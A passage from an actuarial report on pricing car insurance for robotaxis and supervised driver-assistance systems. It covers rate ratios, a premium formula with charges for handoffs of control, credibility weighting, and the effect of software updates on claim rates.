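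The definition of a crash can change the result more than anything else. Companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA during most of the IIHS study period, including trivial ones that no driver would report. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 reported crashes on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles. That is 1.8 times the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, which would make Waymo look far more dangerous than people. Counting only the 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported lowers the ratio to 0.32. Tesla's mismatch between airbag crashes and tow-away crashes is the same error, but it makes Tesla look safer.

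Insurers can avoid most of this by counting paid claims under the same type of cover in both modes and allowing the same length of time for claims to arrive. A robotaxi company knows about a crash immediately, but a claim against a private driver can take months to appear. If the insurer counts both too early, the human rate looks too low.

### Rate ratios an underwriter can defend

The table gives the ratios that the evidence supports for claim or crash frequency, with ordinary human driving as 1.

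| Who is driving and who is watching | Defensible ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's software, no one at the wheel, in cities where it has a long record | 0.25–0.40 | Teoh and colleagues, police-reportable crashes |
| Waymo's software, no one at the wheel, in a new city | 0.40–0.65 | The San Francisco result as a cautious upper limit |
| Waymo's software with a trained specialist | 0.02–0.12 | Di Lillo and colleagues, property damage claims |
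| FSD with its owner supervising | 0.5–1.0 | Tesla's figures at the low end, no proven benefit at the high end |

The Swiss Re studies would support ratios below 0.25 for Waymo's liability claims. An underwriter could use those ratios for liability cover alone, but the IIHS range is safer for a policy that also covers damage to the robotaxi.

The range for FSD is wide because nobody outside Tesla has the data to narrow it. The low end matches Tesla's overall reduction of 52%. Most of the known faults in Tesla's figures make FSD look better than it is, so the true ratio is more likely to be above 0.5 than below it. In the highway comparison, if a longer attribution window and missing crash reports moved 47 collisions, a third of the FSD total, from the manual record to the FSD record, the ratio would rise from 0.55 to 0.75. The figure of 47 is a guess, but not an extreme one, and the calculation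 ignores any difference between owners who use FSD and those who don't. An insurer without its own claims data could reasonably start at about 0.75 for FSD miles.

Lemonade's half-price rate implies a ratio of about 0.5, at the optimistic end of the range. If the true ratio is 0.75, each FSD mile costs 50% more in claims than the rate allows for. The base rate gives Lemonade some protection, because in the earlier $120 example a customer who uses FSD for every mile saves only a quarter of the bill. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the base rate pays for crashes, since it also has to cover theft, hail and office costs, which are the same whoever is driving.

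## Calculating a premium when control switches

The rate ratios for Waymo and FSD compare miles in one mode with miles in another. They put no price on the moment when control changes hands, so an underwriter who only multiplies miles by rates ends up burying handoff losses in one of the modes. Extending the earlier sum for a car with two modes gives every mode and every kind of handoff its own entry:

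pure premium = sum over modes of (exposure × claim frequency × severity) + sum over handoff types of (number of handoffs × loss probability × severity)

In symbols:

P = Σₘ (Eₘ × fₘ × sₘ) + Σₕ (nₕ × qₕ × cₕ)

For each mode m, E is the number of miles, f is the number of claims per mile, and s is the average cost of a claim. For each type of handoff h, n is the number of handoffs in the policy period, q is the extra chance of a claim from each handoff, and c is the average cost of those claims.

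That extra chance leaves out the claims that ordinary driving over the same distance would have produced, because the first sum already includes them.

P covers crashes only, so theft and hail belong in a fixed part of the bill.

### One car for one year

A hypothetical car covers 12,000 miles in a year, half driven by hand and half with driver assistance engaged. The driver takes back control 600 times, or once every 10 miles driven with assistance. The rates and costs below are invented.

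| | Amount | Claims per million | Expected claims | Average claim | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual miles | 6,000 | 4 | 0.024 | $6,000 | $144 |
| Engaged miles | 6,000 | 2 | 0.012 | $7,000 | $84 |
| Handoffs | 600 | 5 | 0.003 | $9,000 | $27 |
| Total | | | 0.039 | | $255 |

If 75 cents of each premium dollar goes to claims, the customer pays $340. Claims that arise while the system is engaged cost more on average in this example because owners use it mostly on faster roads. Handoff claims cost the most, based on a guess that a driver who has just taken over has had little time to slow down.

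A manual mile costs 2.4 cents, an engaged mile costs 1.4 cents and a handoff costs 4.5 cents. Each engaged mile therefore saves one cent, so the system has to drive for 4.5 miles to offset the cost of the handoff at the end. If a driver's engaged stretches average three miles, each engaged mile costs 1.4 + 4.5 ÷ 3 = 2.9 cents including the handoff, which is more than driving by hand. The system can therefore save money for one owner and add costs for another with an identical car and the same engaged mileage, depending on the average length of their engaged stretches.

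The figure of 5 claims per million handoffs is also an average over routine and urgent handoffs. Perhaps 570 of the 600 are routine, such as leaving a motorway, with 1 claim per million, and the other 30 are urgent, with 81 per million. The total is still 0.003 claims, but a routine handoff now costs 0.9 cents and an urgent one costs 73 cents. A driver whose 600 handoffs are all routine should cost $5.40, one fifth of the $27 in the table.

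The mode the driver is leaving probably matters as well. Pérez-Marín and Guillen cite work by Strand and colleagues (2014) in which people coped better with a failure when the automation had been doing less of the driving. A Level 3 handoff should therefore have its own q. Switches from person to machine should also have their own, though the example sets their cost at zero for lack of evidence.

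### The same $27 on either side

An insurer with only two rates, one for each mode, has to include the $27 of handoff losses in those rates. If it counts them against the machine, engaged miles cost $84 + $27 = $111, which is 23% less than the $144 for the same number of manual miles. If it counts them against the person, manual miles cost $171 and engaged miles cost $84, which is 51% less. A carmaker using a short attribution window could therefore truthfully advertise a discount close to 51%, and a critic using a long one could truthfully reply that it is 23%.

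Both versions reproduce this year's $255, so we can't tell from this year's claims which is right. They give different results when the customer's habits change. Next year the car covers 9,000 engaged miles and 3,000 manual miles, still with 600 handoffs.

| How the insurer treats handoffs | Manual rate per mile | Engaged rate per mile | Premium this year | Premium next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
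| Separate charge of 4.5 cents each | 2.40 cents | 1.40 cents | $255 | $225.00 |
| Counted against the machine | 2.40 cents | 1.85 cents | $255 | $238.50 |
| Counted against the person | 2.85 cents | 1.40 cents | $255 | $211.50 |

Each two-rate version is correct under a different assumption about handoffs. If the number of handoffs rises in proportion to engaged miles, to 900, the true cost next year is $238.50. If it falls in proportion to manual miles, to 300, the true cost is $211.50. Counting handoffs against the machine is the safer fallback for customers who are starting to use a system, because more use usually means more switching. When software drives from door to door, more use replaces short manual stretches and removes handoffs, so the other version may fit better.

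### Published models and the missing term

In the trade publication PropertyCasualty360, insurance lawyer Holden Benon proposed pricing insurance by mode for private Level 4 cars whose owners can still choose to drive. Under his "split usage-based insurance", the owner has ordinary driver's cover while driving, and the price, limits and conditions change when the car takes over. His precedent is ride-hailing in California, where the regulator requires the company to provide set limits of cover in each of three periods of a driver's work: waiting for a request, travelling to the passenger and carrying the passenger. Zachery Trump's undergraduate thesis, *Potential Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on the Insurance Industry* (2021), draws the same parallel with Uber for Level 2 and Level 3 cars.

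The comparison with ride-hailing insurance helps in writing the policy but not in pricing the switch. When a ride-hailing driver accepts a request, the insurance period changes but the same person keeps driving, so the change itself adds no insurance cost.

*Semi-autonomous vehicle motor insurance* (Sheehan and colleagues, 2017) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked risk factors in which each factor's probabilities depend on the factors that feed into it. Changing one factor, such as who is in control, changes the predicted losses. The network's settings for driver control and vehicle control would provide the values for the first sum in the formula. The second sum would need another setting for the seconds when control is switching, and somebody would have to estimate its probabilities.

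Pricing models for driverless fleets don't need a term for handing over control, because they have no human driver. For example, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) models claims per million autonomous miles by city, software version and period. Otuteye and colleagues exclude Level 2 and Level 3 cars because the law keeps a human operator responsible for them, and they point to research that adds driver assistance to pricing models built around human drivers. Shared control falls between these two kinds of model, since the first has no driver and the second treats the machine as a feature of the driver's car.

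Actuaries have experience with several kinds of exposure at once. Paefgen, Staake and Fleisch (2014), in *Multivariate exposure modeling of accident risk*, split recorded mileage by driving conditions and compared vehicles that had been in accidents with vehicles that had not. Pérez-Marín and Guillen report that the study found higher risk at nightfall, at weekends, on urban roads, and at speeds of 0–30 and 90–120 km/h. Miles driven manually and miles driven with the AI system engaged could be two more categories.

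An insurer should add the expected claims from manual and engaged miles, because the two are separate driving and each claim arises in one or the other. If the insurer multiplied them, 100 more engaged miles would cost extra for a customer who also drove a lot by hand, and there is no reason they should. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking with Telematics Data* (2021) describes a model by Boucher and colleagues that does multiply, combining an effect for distance driven with an effect for time insured. Multiplication makes sense there because distance and time both measure the same driving.

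*Microscopic Traffic Models, Accidents, and Insurance Losses* (Kim, Kleiber and Weber, 2022) adds up losses across traffic scenarios. It simulates traffic, because new kinds of autonomous fleet have no loss records yet, and gives each scenario its own accident rate. In this model, the year's losses depend on how often each scenario occurs and not on the order. That assumption fails when control switches, because handoffs affect losses and their number depends on the order. Thirty miles driven by hand followed by thirty with the system engaged contain one switch, while the same sixty miles in alternating two-mile stretches contain 29. Counting the handoffs accounts for the part of the order that affects the price.

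The closest match to the full formula comes from life and disability insurance. *Aggregate Markov models in life insurance* (2022) describes an insured person who moves between states, such as healthy and disabled. The contract pays at one rate while the person stays in a state, and can also pay a lump sum when the person moves to another. *Matrix calculations for inhomogeneous Markov reward processes* (2019) uses the same structure to calculate reserves, the money an insurer holds for future payments. Replacing the payment rate with the expected crash cost per mile, and the lump sum with the expected cost of a handoff, turns the life insurer's model into P. A car insurer that bills monthly has an easier job in one respect, because it can count changes of state afterwards, while a life insurer must forecast them decades ahead.

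Tesla already uses a two-mode sum. Under version 3.0 of its *Safety Score*, manual miles get a score out of 100 and every FSD mile scores 100. Tesla averages the two in proportion to miles, so a driver who scores 80 by hand and uses FSD for half their miles gets 90. Because the manual score falls in a straight line as predicted collisions rise, averaging scores is the same as averaging collision rates. A score of 100 corresponds to 0.33 predicted collisions per million miles, 80 to 0.68, and 90 to the midpoint of 0.50.

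Tesla therefore prices FSD as if it crashed as rarely as a driver with a perfect score of 100. Tesla assigns that score to FSD miles instead of calculating it with its formula for manual driving. On that assumption, using FSD halves the predicted collisions of a driver who scores 80 and doesn't change those of a driver who scores 100. Tesla has no general charge for handoffs.

*From semi to fully autonomous vehicles* (Bellet, Cunneen and colleagues, 2019) describes driving with automation as a cycle of human-machine transitions and identifies implications for insurance, but its model is theoretical. The pricing formula therefore combines existing methods, taking rates by mode from usage-based car insurance and a price for each transition from life insurance. None of these works tests the combination on car claims.

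### When the risk fades after a handoff

A fixed charge per handoff treats the danger as if it arrived all at once. In reality it is probably highest just after the driver takes over and fades as the driver settles. Disability insurers have a version of this too. In *Disability insurance with collective health claims* (2025), the payments can depend on how long the person has been in the current state as well as on which state it is. For a car, a simple form is:

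claim rate t seconds after a handoff = normal manual rate × (1 + a × exp(−t ÷ τ))

Here a sets how much higher the rate is at the start, and τ (tau) sets how slowly the extra risk fades. After τ seconds, about 37% of the initial extra remains. Adding up the extra risk over all the seconds that follow gives one number:

q = normal manual rate per second × a × τ

At 60 mph, a car covers one sixtieth of a mile per second, so 4 claims per million miles is 4 ÷ 60 claims per million seconds. If a is 15 and τ is 5 seconds, the claim rate starts at 16 times normal, and q = (4 ÷ 60) × 15 × 5 = 5 claims per million handoffs. This matches the worked example, so the insurer can charge 4.5 cents per handoff without using the curve.

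Other curves lead to the same price. With a at 5 and τ at 15 seconds, the risk starts lower and lasts longer, and q is still 5 per million. But the choice of curve changes how many of the claims an attribution window catches:

| Share of extra claims inside the window | 5 seconds | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast fade (a = 15, τ = 5) | 63% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Slow fade (a = 5, τ = 15) | 28% | 63% | 86% |

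An insurer that uses Tesla's five-second window would miss more than a third of handoff losses on the fast curve and nearly three quarters on the slow one, and would count those losses in the manual rate instead. A 30-second window works well on the fast curve and tolerably on the slow one.

The single charge is too high when the driver gives control back before the risk has faded. On the fast curve, a driver who re-engages the system after three seconds has been through only 45% of the extra risk but would still pay the full 4.5 cents. Drivers who tap the brake to correct the car and switch the system straight back on would pay for risk they mostly avoided. The charge also depends on speed. At 30 mph the car covers half the distance in the same time, so q halves unless the slower road has more claims per mile, as town streets usually do. For a requested handoff, the baseline should be the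 engaged rate until the driver takes over.

q may also rise as use grows. Trump's thesis quotes Hancock's warning that drivers who rarely have to respond will rarely respond when they must. If an update doubles the average engaged stretch from 10 miles to 20, the 600 handoffs become 300, and their cost under the formula falls from $27 to $13.50. But if drivers' skills also fade and q rises from 5 to 8 per million, the cost falls only to $21.60.

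### Estimating the handoff charge

The plainest way to estimate the rates is to fit one equation to many customers' records:

expected claims = f₁ × manual miles + f₂ × engaged miles + q × handoffs

The insurer estimates f₁, f₂ and q from past claims, as in ordinary telematics pricing. This quickly becomes difficult when the insurer has only totals for each customer.

If the true rates are 2 claims per million engaged miles and 5 per million handoffs, and every customer hands over exactly once per 10 engaged miles, the combined rate is 2 + 5 ÷ 10 = 2.5 claims per million engaged miles. The insurer can measure this total but can't tell how much of it comes from handoffs. A rate of 2.5 per million miles with no handoff risk would give the same total, as would 1.5 per million miles with 10 per million handoffs. All three pairs of rates predict the same claims as long as everyone keeps switching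 at the same pace. If an update lengthens the average stretch to 20 miles, the true total falls to 2.25, while the other two pairs predict 2.5 and 2.0.

An insurer can separate the risk of handoffs from the risk of engaged miles by comparing customers who switch at different rates. A group with one handoff every 5 miles should have 3 claims per million engaged miles, and a group with one every 20 miles should have 2.25. Dividing the gap of 0.75 by the difference in handoffs per mile, 0.15, recovers the rate of 5 claims per million handoffs. This method needs a lot of data. With 10 million engaged miles in each group, chance alone leaves a 95% range of about −4.5 to 14.5 claims per million handoffs, which is too wide to be useful. With 100 million miles in each group, the range is 2 to 8. Both ranges assume that the groups differ only in how often they switch, but frequent switchers may also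 be more nervous or drive more in towns.

Timestamps improve the estimate far more than extra miles do. The same 200 million engaged miles contain 25 million handoffs. An insurer that separately counts claims from the 30 seconds after each handoff should find about 175. Ordinary manual driving would have produced 50 claims over the same distance, which is half a mile per handoff at 60 mph. That leaves 125 claims, or 5 per million handoffs again, but now with a range of about 4 to 6. This method also avoids comparing different kinds of customer.

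Machines hand over control at hard moments, as the SU7 crash showed, and timestamps don't correct for this. Subtracting the average manual rate doesn't either, because places like those roadworks are much more dangerous than the average road.

Suppose a fifth of handoffs happen at places like roadworks, where a person already at the wheel would have 20 claims per million miles instead of 4. Over the half mile after each handoff, the road alone adds 0.2 × 0.5 × (20 − 4) = 1.6 claims per million handoffs. The change of control then accounts for only 3.4 of the 5 claims per million handoffs. In the worked example, the handoff entry falls from $27 to about $18, and the remaining $9 or so is the cost of difficult roads.

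The total premium is $255 either way, but the error matters when the number of handoffs changes. If an update lets the car drive itself through roadworks, an insurer that credits the maker with the full 4.5 cents for each avoided handoff will cut the price too far, because the roadworks are still a risk that the car now has to handle.

A better baseline comes from other customers who drove by hand through the same place at about the same hour. If there are too few of them, the insurer can look for handoffs unrelated to danger. For example, a hands-free system that works only on mapped highways returns control where the map ends, whether or not the road is difficult there. Losses after those handoffs more closely reflect the effect of the change of control alone. They would still understate losses from emergency handoffs, because the driver can anticipate the end of the map.

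When there are too few claims for these calculations, Otuteye and colleagues suggest using simulated and near-miss collisions to estimate how often an autonomous vehicle would be liable. Near misses are probably most useful for estimating the shape of the risk curve, such as whether hard braking becomes rare again after 5 seconds or 20. Insurers still need claims to set the curve's height, because nobody knows how many near misses after a takeover correspond to one crash.

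### What the bill encourages

Prices affect behaviour, which supporters of usage-based insurance see as a benefit. *Pay-As-You-Drive Insurance Pricing Model* (2019) argues that lump-sum premiums lead to too much driving and too many accidents. In Carrier Management, Rick Gorvett of the Casualty Actuarial Society's task force on automated vehicles notes that accurate pricing gives people a reason to buy safer cars. Pricing by mode also affects whether the person or the system drives at a given moment, and an accurate price can do harm in that case.

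Billing the customer for each takeover, at 4.5 cents or 6 cents with expenses, would collect the $27. It could also discourage drivers from taking over when they should. The charge would not deter a driver about to hit a pedestrian, but most takeovers are less clear-cut. If an app lists every takeover as a charge, a driver who is uneasy about how the car is approaching a bend learns to wait and see. If the charge led the driver to skip 1% of the 600 takeovers, and each of those six carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $9,000 claim, the expected cost would be $54, twice the $27 collected.

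Tesla avoids most of this problem. Its Safety Score leaves out the first five seconds after the driver switches the automation off, so braking sharply in an emergency doesn't count. Only a forced disengagement, which follows ignored warnings, lowers the score. Tesla tells drivers to avoid one by watching the road and keeping their hands on the wheel. A forced disengagement multiplies predicted collisions by 1.18 and lowers an otherwise perfect score to about 96.6. Charging for ignored warnings is sensible because the driver controls that behaviour and the charge encourages attention. Five seconds seems short, though, since about a quarter of Wang and Zhou's closing conflicts lasted longer.

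Charging by mode also makes a takeover slightly more expensive even without a handoff charge, because miles driven by hand cost more. At the hypothetical Lemonade rates of 6 cents a mile by hand and 3 cents engaged, driving half a mile by hand adds 1.5 cents. An insurer can remove this extra charge by billing the first mile after each takeover at the engaged rate. In the worked example, that would cost the insurer at most 600 × 1 cent = $6 a year. The lower rate should apply only after an engaged stretch of a mile or more. Otherwise, a customer could get cheap manual miles by switching the system on for a second at a time.

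Cheap engaged miles create a bigger problem, since they reward people for using the system where it is weak. The averages in the worked example could conceal the following costs per mile, with engaged driving 80% on motorways and manual driving split evenly:

| | Manual | Engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 1.2 cents | 0.6 cents |
| Town | 3.6 cents | 4.6 cents |
| Average at current use | 2.4 cents | 1.4 cents |

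The system halves the expected claims cost of motorway miles and raises that of town miles by 28%. If a customer who pays the average rates switches 1,000 town miles from manual driving to the system, the town has more crashes and expected claims rise by $10, but the customer's bill falls by $10. The insurer loses $20.

Lemonade told state legislators that its approach ties premiums to real-time road risk, but its flat 50% discount does not change with visibility. The discount is hardest to defend when visibility is poor. Recamara reports that in March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of about 3.2 million Teslas to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before seeking a recall. The agency had found that FSD may have failed to detect glare and airborne obstructions, or to warn drivers about them, until immediately before a crash. In those conditions, the customer pays half price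 for miles that may end in a handoff without notice.

Tesla Insurance's score-based premium gives drivers a stronger incentive to engage FSD than its capped discount does. A customer who already gets the full discount gains nothing by engaging FSD on one more doubtful road. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance* also describes a premium based on the combined Safety Score. A driver who scores 80 by hand gains 0.2 points for every extra percentage point of miles driven with FSD engaged, up to 100%. Tesla says it may cap changes in the score in some states, which would weaken the incentive there.

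A tariff can avoid both bad incentives if the insurer uses handoff data to set rates for a class of customers and never to bill an individual. The $27 spread over 6,000 engaged miles is 0.45 cents a mile, so the engaged motorway rate becomes 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05 cents. In towns, the insurer charges the manual rate in both modes:

| | Manual | Engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 1.2 cents | 1.05 cents |
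| Town | 3.6 cents | 3.6 cents |
| Fixed charge | $1.45 a month | |

At current use, the mileage charges bring in $237.60, and the fixed charge supplies the other $17.40 needed to reach $255. Taking over costs the customer almost nothing on a motorway and nothing in town, so the customer has no financial reason to engage the system in town. The insurer still loses money on a customer who does. It could charge the full cost of using the system in town, but it rarely knows that cost well enough when the system is new.

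The motorway discount is now only 12.5%, which makes the policy harder to sell than one that offers half price, but it requires little of the customer. Pérez-Marín and Guillen cite research by Tselentis and colleagues in which drivers were less likely to choose usage-based insurance the more it required them to slow down. Drivers would probably also resist a tariff that penalised every use of the system in town. The insurer can apply the town rule to other conditions by withholding the discount wherever the owner's manual advises against using the system. The policy should list those conditions in advance, because drivers can't respond to a rule they first see on the bill.

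Averaging handoff costs across customers means that people who switch rarely subsidise people who switch constantly. A customer with 2,400 handoffs on the same mileage costs $81 more than the average. If there are enough such customers to matter, the insurer can charge for switching the system on instead of for taking over. Each engaged stretch starts with an activation and ends with a takeover, so 600 activations at 4.5 cents bring in the same $27, and the driver has already been charged before deciding whether to step in. The driver might still put off a takeover to avoid paying to re-engage, so re-engaging within five minutes should be free. If that covers a third of activations, the other 400 have to cost 6.75 cents each to bring in the same amount.

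## Setting rates when claims are few and the software keeps changing

A per-mile tariff needs a loss rate for each mode and type of road, and a new system has few claims from which to estimate them. Actuaries handle thin data by mixing the insured's own record with a wider benchmark:

estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × benchmark

Z is the credibility, a weight between 0 and 1. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, use the example of carpenters whose recent claims indicate a rate of $5 per $100 of payroll when the current rate is $10. With Z at 0.4, the new rate would be $8.

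### How many claims earn full weight

Claim counts vary by chance. Under the Poisson model, a count with an expected value of n has a standard deviation, or typical variation, of √n. With 100 expected claims that is 10 claims, or 10%, and with 10,000 it is 100 claims, or 1%. The usual standard gives a record full weight when there is a 90% chance that the count falls within 5% of its expected value. About 90% of outcomes on a bell curve lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, so:

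0.05 × n = 1.645 × √n, which gives n = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² = 1,082

At 2 claims per million engaged miles, an insurer would need 541 million miles to see 1,082 claims. That is about 90,000 cars driven for a year, at the 6,000 engaged miles a year in the earlier worked example. Accepting a 10% error cuts the standard to 271 claims, while requiring 95% certainty raises it to 1,537. Mahler and Dean admit that some of these choices date back decades.

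The standard of 1,082 claims accounts only for variation in the number of claims. If claim sizes also vary, the insurer needs more claims. In a worked example from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2011), the standard deviation of claim size is 1.5 times the average, which raises the standard to 1,082 × (1 + 1.5²), or about 3,517 claims.

An insurer with fewer than 1,082 claims gives the claims record a weight of Z = √(claims ÷ 1,082). According to Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, the square root keeps the chance variation in the blended estimate at the level a full-sized record would have. A fleet with 50 claims in 20 million miles has a rate of 2.5 claims per million miles and a weight of 0.215. Blending that rate with a benchmark of 2 gives 2.11.

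The square-root rule keeps prices stable, but it takes no account of how well the benchmark fits. Bühlmann credibility, a method from the 1960s, does:

Z = miles ÷ (miles + K)

K is the average claim rate divided by the variance of the true rates among comparable fleets. Suppose the average is 2 claims per million miles and fleets typically differ from it by 20%, or 0.4. K is then 2 ÷ 0.4² = 12.5 million miles, and the claims record of a fleet with 25 million miles, enough for 50 expected claims, gets a weight of 0.67. The square-root rule's 0.215 would be right only if fleets typically differed from the average by about 7%. The defensible ratios for FSD alone run from 0.5 to 1.0, a much wider spread, so for AI systems the square-root rule gives the benchmark far too much weight.

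### What a claim-free record rules out

If the true rate is r claims per million miles, the chance of driving m million miles without a claim is exp(−r × m). That chance falls to 5% when r × m is 3, so a claim-free record makes any rate above 3 ÷ m implausible. For example, ten million claim-free miles make rates above 0.3 claims per million miles implausible.

The square-root rule handles this case badly. At the benchmark rate of 2 claims per million miles, the fleet should have had 20 claims, so the rule gives the fleet's own record a weight of 0.136 and produces a blended rate of 1.73. A fleet with a true rate of 1.73 would have about a 1 in 33 million chance of driving ten million miles without a claim. An underwriter seeing this record should conclude that the benchmark is wrong. Bühlmann's formula, with fleets assumed to differ by 50%, gives a blended rate of 0.33.

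A clean record is much weaker evidence about rare, expensive claims. Suppose a system causes an average of one $2 million claim per 100 million miles. It would have a 90% chance of driving 10 million miles without one, yet these claims would cost 2 cents a mile, more than the 1.4 cents charged for an engaged mile in the worked example. Ruling out such a rate takes 300 million miles without a severe claim.

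### A robotaxi fleet priced step by step

Otuteye and colleagues, who worked at the robotaxi company Cruise, multiply the speed factor described earlier by factors for where and when the fleet operates, how many people ride in each car, the car's weight and design, the policy limit, and the absence of drunk or distracted driving. Driving at night tends to raise the cost, and driving without passengers lowers it.

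In an invented example, a $50,000 average claim multiplied by factors of 0.44 for speed, 1.2 for occupants and 1.1 for night driving becomes about $29,000. Errors in the factors also multiply, so if each of the three is 20% too low, the result is about half what it should be.

The case study is a fictitious company that plans to drive 125 million miles in New York in 2023. It expects one collision per 100,000 miles. Based on near misses and simulations, the car is fully at fault in 20% of collisions, half at fault in 40% and not at fault in the other 40%. The company already has 200 injury claims from the previous 18 months, costing 15 cents a mile.

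| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 125 million ÷ 100,000 | 1,250 |
| Collisions with some blame | 1,250 × 60% | 750 |
| Injury claims | 750 × 20% | 150 |
| Average injury claim | 1.582 people × $108,333 each, after sharing blame | $171,381 |
| Forecast cost | 150 × $171,381 ÷ 125 million miles | 21 cents a mile |
| Weight before discounting | √(200 ÷ 4,713) | 20.6% |
| Weight after discounting | 20.6% × exp(−0.2 × 1.75) | 14.5% |
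| Blended cost | 14.5% × 15 cents + 85.5% × 21 cents | 20 cents a mile |

The standard is 4,713 claims instead of 1,082 because a few injury claims cost far more than the rest. The exponential term gives older data less weight. In it, 1.75 is the number of years from the middle of the record to the middle of the forecast year, and 0.2 is the assumed annual rate at which the record loses relevance. Over 100,000 simulated years, the total averaged $25.7 million, with a standard deviation of $3.5 million.

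The 21-cent blended cost is weakly supported because 85.5% of the weight is on the company's own forecast, for which Otuteye and colleagues take the collision rate from the operator's safety target. If the fleet instead has a collision every 50,000 miles, the forecast doubles and the blended cost rises to 37 cents. An outside insurer should start from a human claim rate and a defensible rate ratio, then give the company's target weight only to the extent that the company met past targets.

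Here the discount raises the price, from 19.4 to 19.8 cents, even though its justification is that the software is getting safer and old claims overstate future costs. This happens because discounting the company's record only moves the price towards the forecast, and the record is cheaper than the forecast. An insurer that believes the software has improved has to include that improvement in the forecast.

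### What an update does to old claims

Every calculation so far assumes that the claim rate stays constant. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives software updates as one reason this assumption can fail. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims from 500 million engaged miles, a rate of 2 per million. An update then raises the true rate to 3 per million, but the insurer doesn't know this yet. The table compares four ways of estimating the new rate, assuming claims arrive at exactly the true rate.

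| Method | After 1 million new miles (3 claims) | After 50 million new miles (150 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Pool old and new miles | 2.00 | 2.09 |
| Count old miles at a quarter of their weight | 2.01 | 2.29 |
| Treat the version as new | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Borrow from the old version | 2.07 | 2.80 |

Pooling claims from old and new versions of the software makes the estimate slow to adjust because the old record is so large. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) explains that the more data an assessor has on an old system, the more slowly the estimate corrects for the new one, and recommends modelling the expected change instead. Discounting older claims helps a little, but a discount based on the calendar is the same for a year without updates as for a year with ten.

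Treating each version as new looks perfect in the table only because the table assumes that claims occur exactly as expected. With three expected claims, there is a 5% chance of seeing none and an 8% chance of seeing six or more. Prices would jump with every release, and a version that lasts three months might never have enough claims to make measurement worthwhile.

The last row uses Bühlmann's formula with the old version as the benchmark and assumes a typical change of 20% per update. The estimate barely moves after three claims but is most of the way to the true value after 150. This is the best default, provided the 20% is based on the changes seen after past updates. The figure should be larger for an update that changes how the car hands over control.

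Jang applies the same idea to cities and versions together, using 648 Waymo crashes reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026 and an estimated 116 million miles. The overall rate was 5.59 crashes per million miles, which isn't a claim rate because the reports include trivial contacts. Simple Bühlmann weights for the cities ran from 0.12 in Austin to 0.46 in Phoenix, which moved Phoenix's rate from 2.90 to 4.37 and Austin's from 10.15 to 6.12. Austin's raw rate is probably too high, because Jang split recent miles by each city's share of all miles to date, which undercounts recent miles in newer cities.

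Jang also predicted each city's crashes from the other three. A single rate for all cities did far worse than models that let rates differ by city but still used data from the other cities. A more complex model, which relied most on cities with similar roads, predicted no better than one that treated the cities as interchangeable. Jang estimates that it would take about twelve cities to show a benefit, so an insurer can start with the simpler model.

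In Jang's model, the most common software version has about 14 times the crash rate of an earlier one. This gap probably reflects differences in miles driven rather than safety, because Jang's mileage estimates come from city totals that aren't split by version. The problem seems to carry over to forecasts for new cities. The model's median forecast for Boston is 1.18 crashes per million miles, although none of the four existing cities had fewer than 2.90. That forecast appears to leave out the effect of the most common version, which multiplies the rate by about six. To price by version, an insurer needs both the crashes and the miles driven for each version.

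Borrowing also requires judging whether an update could make the system more dangerous. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works out how far an assessor can rely on earlier driving when there is good reason to think the new conditions are no more dangerous, as when a car stays in one city through a change of season. The assessor then needs less new evidence. That assumption is risky for a major software release. Lemonade tells customers that prices fall as FSD versions improve, and Claims Journal (2026) reports that the company expects further cuts with Tesla's updates. In the example above, an insurer that assumed no update could do harm would keep charging for 2 claims per million miles while paying for 3.

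A safer rule is to test that each new version is no more than a set margin worse than the last. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes tests of this kind for AI agents that write their own updates, to be run before an update becomes permanent. The test is slow if it relies on claims alone. At 2 claims per million miles, ruling out that a version is more than 20% worse takes about 80 claims, or 40 million miles, and even then an equally safe version would pass only half the time.

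### When near misses and simulations can stand in

Near misses accumulate much faster than claims. Suppose 10,000 cars drive 5 million engaged miles in the month after an update, and near misses fall from 400 to 300 per million miles. The insurer sees 1,500 near misses instead of the expected 2,000, a gap far too large to be chance. Claims might fall from 10 to 7.5 over the same month, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

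A near-miss count can therefore provide a starting estimate of how much an update changed the claim rate, if the insurer defines near misses identically for both versions and the number of near misses per claim stayed roughly stable through earlier updates. That ratio could still change with a new update. Software that brakes later but more smoothly, for example, could reduce recorded hard braking but cause more crashes. Until claims confirm the 25% improvement, an insurer could reasonably credit half of it and price at 1.75 claims per million instead of 1.5. If the estimate shows a higher claim rate, the insurer should price in the full increase.

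The type of failure matters as well as the number. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that logs recording when software failed, but not how, can support dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Its example is a safety monitor that can either miss a hazard or intervene without need. If an update replaces ten needless interventions with ten missed hazards, the number of failures stays the same, but claims will rise.

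Simulations are better at comparing software versions than at setting a price. The traffic model by Kim and colleagues can run two driving configurations on the same roads and compare the losses, but somebody has to choose the accident probabilities for each traffic scenario. An insurer with no claims can take the ratio of losses between two versions from a simulation and the level of losses from a human benchmark. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns against extrapolating past trends in how often people had to take over from the software. The same caution applies to near misses, so an improvement measured this month doesn't justify lowering rates for improvements expected next year.

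### One fault, many claims

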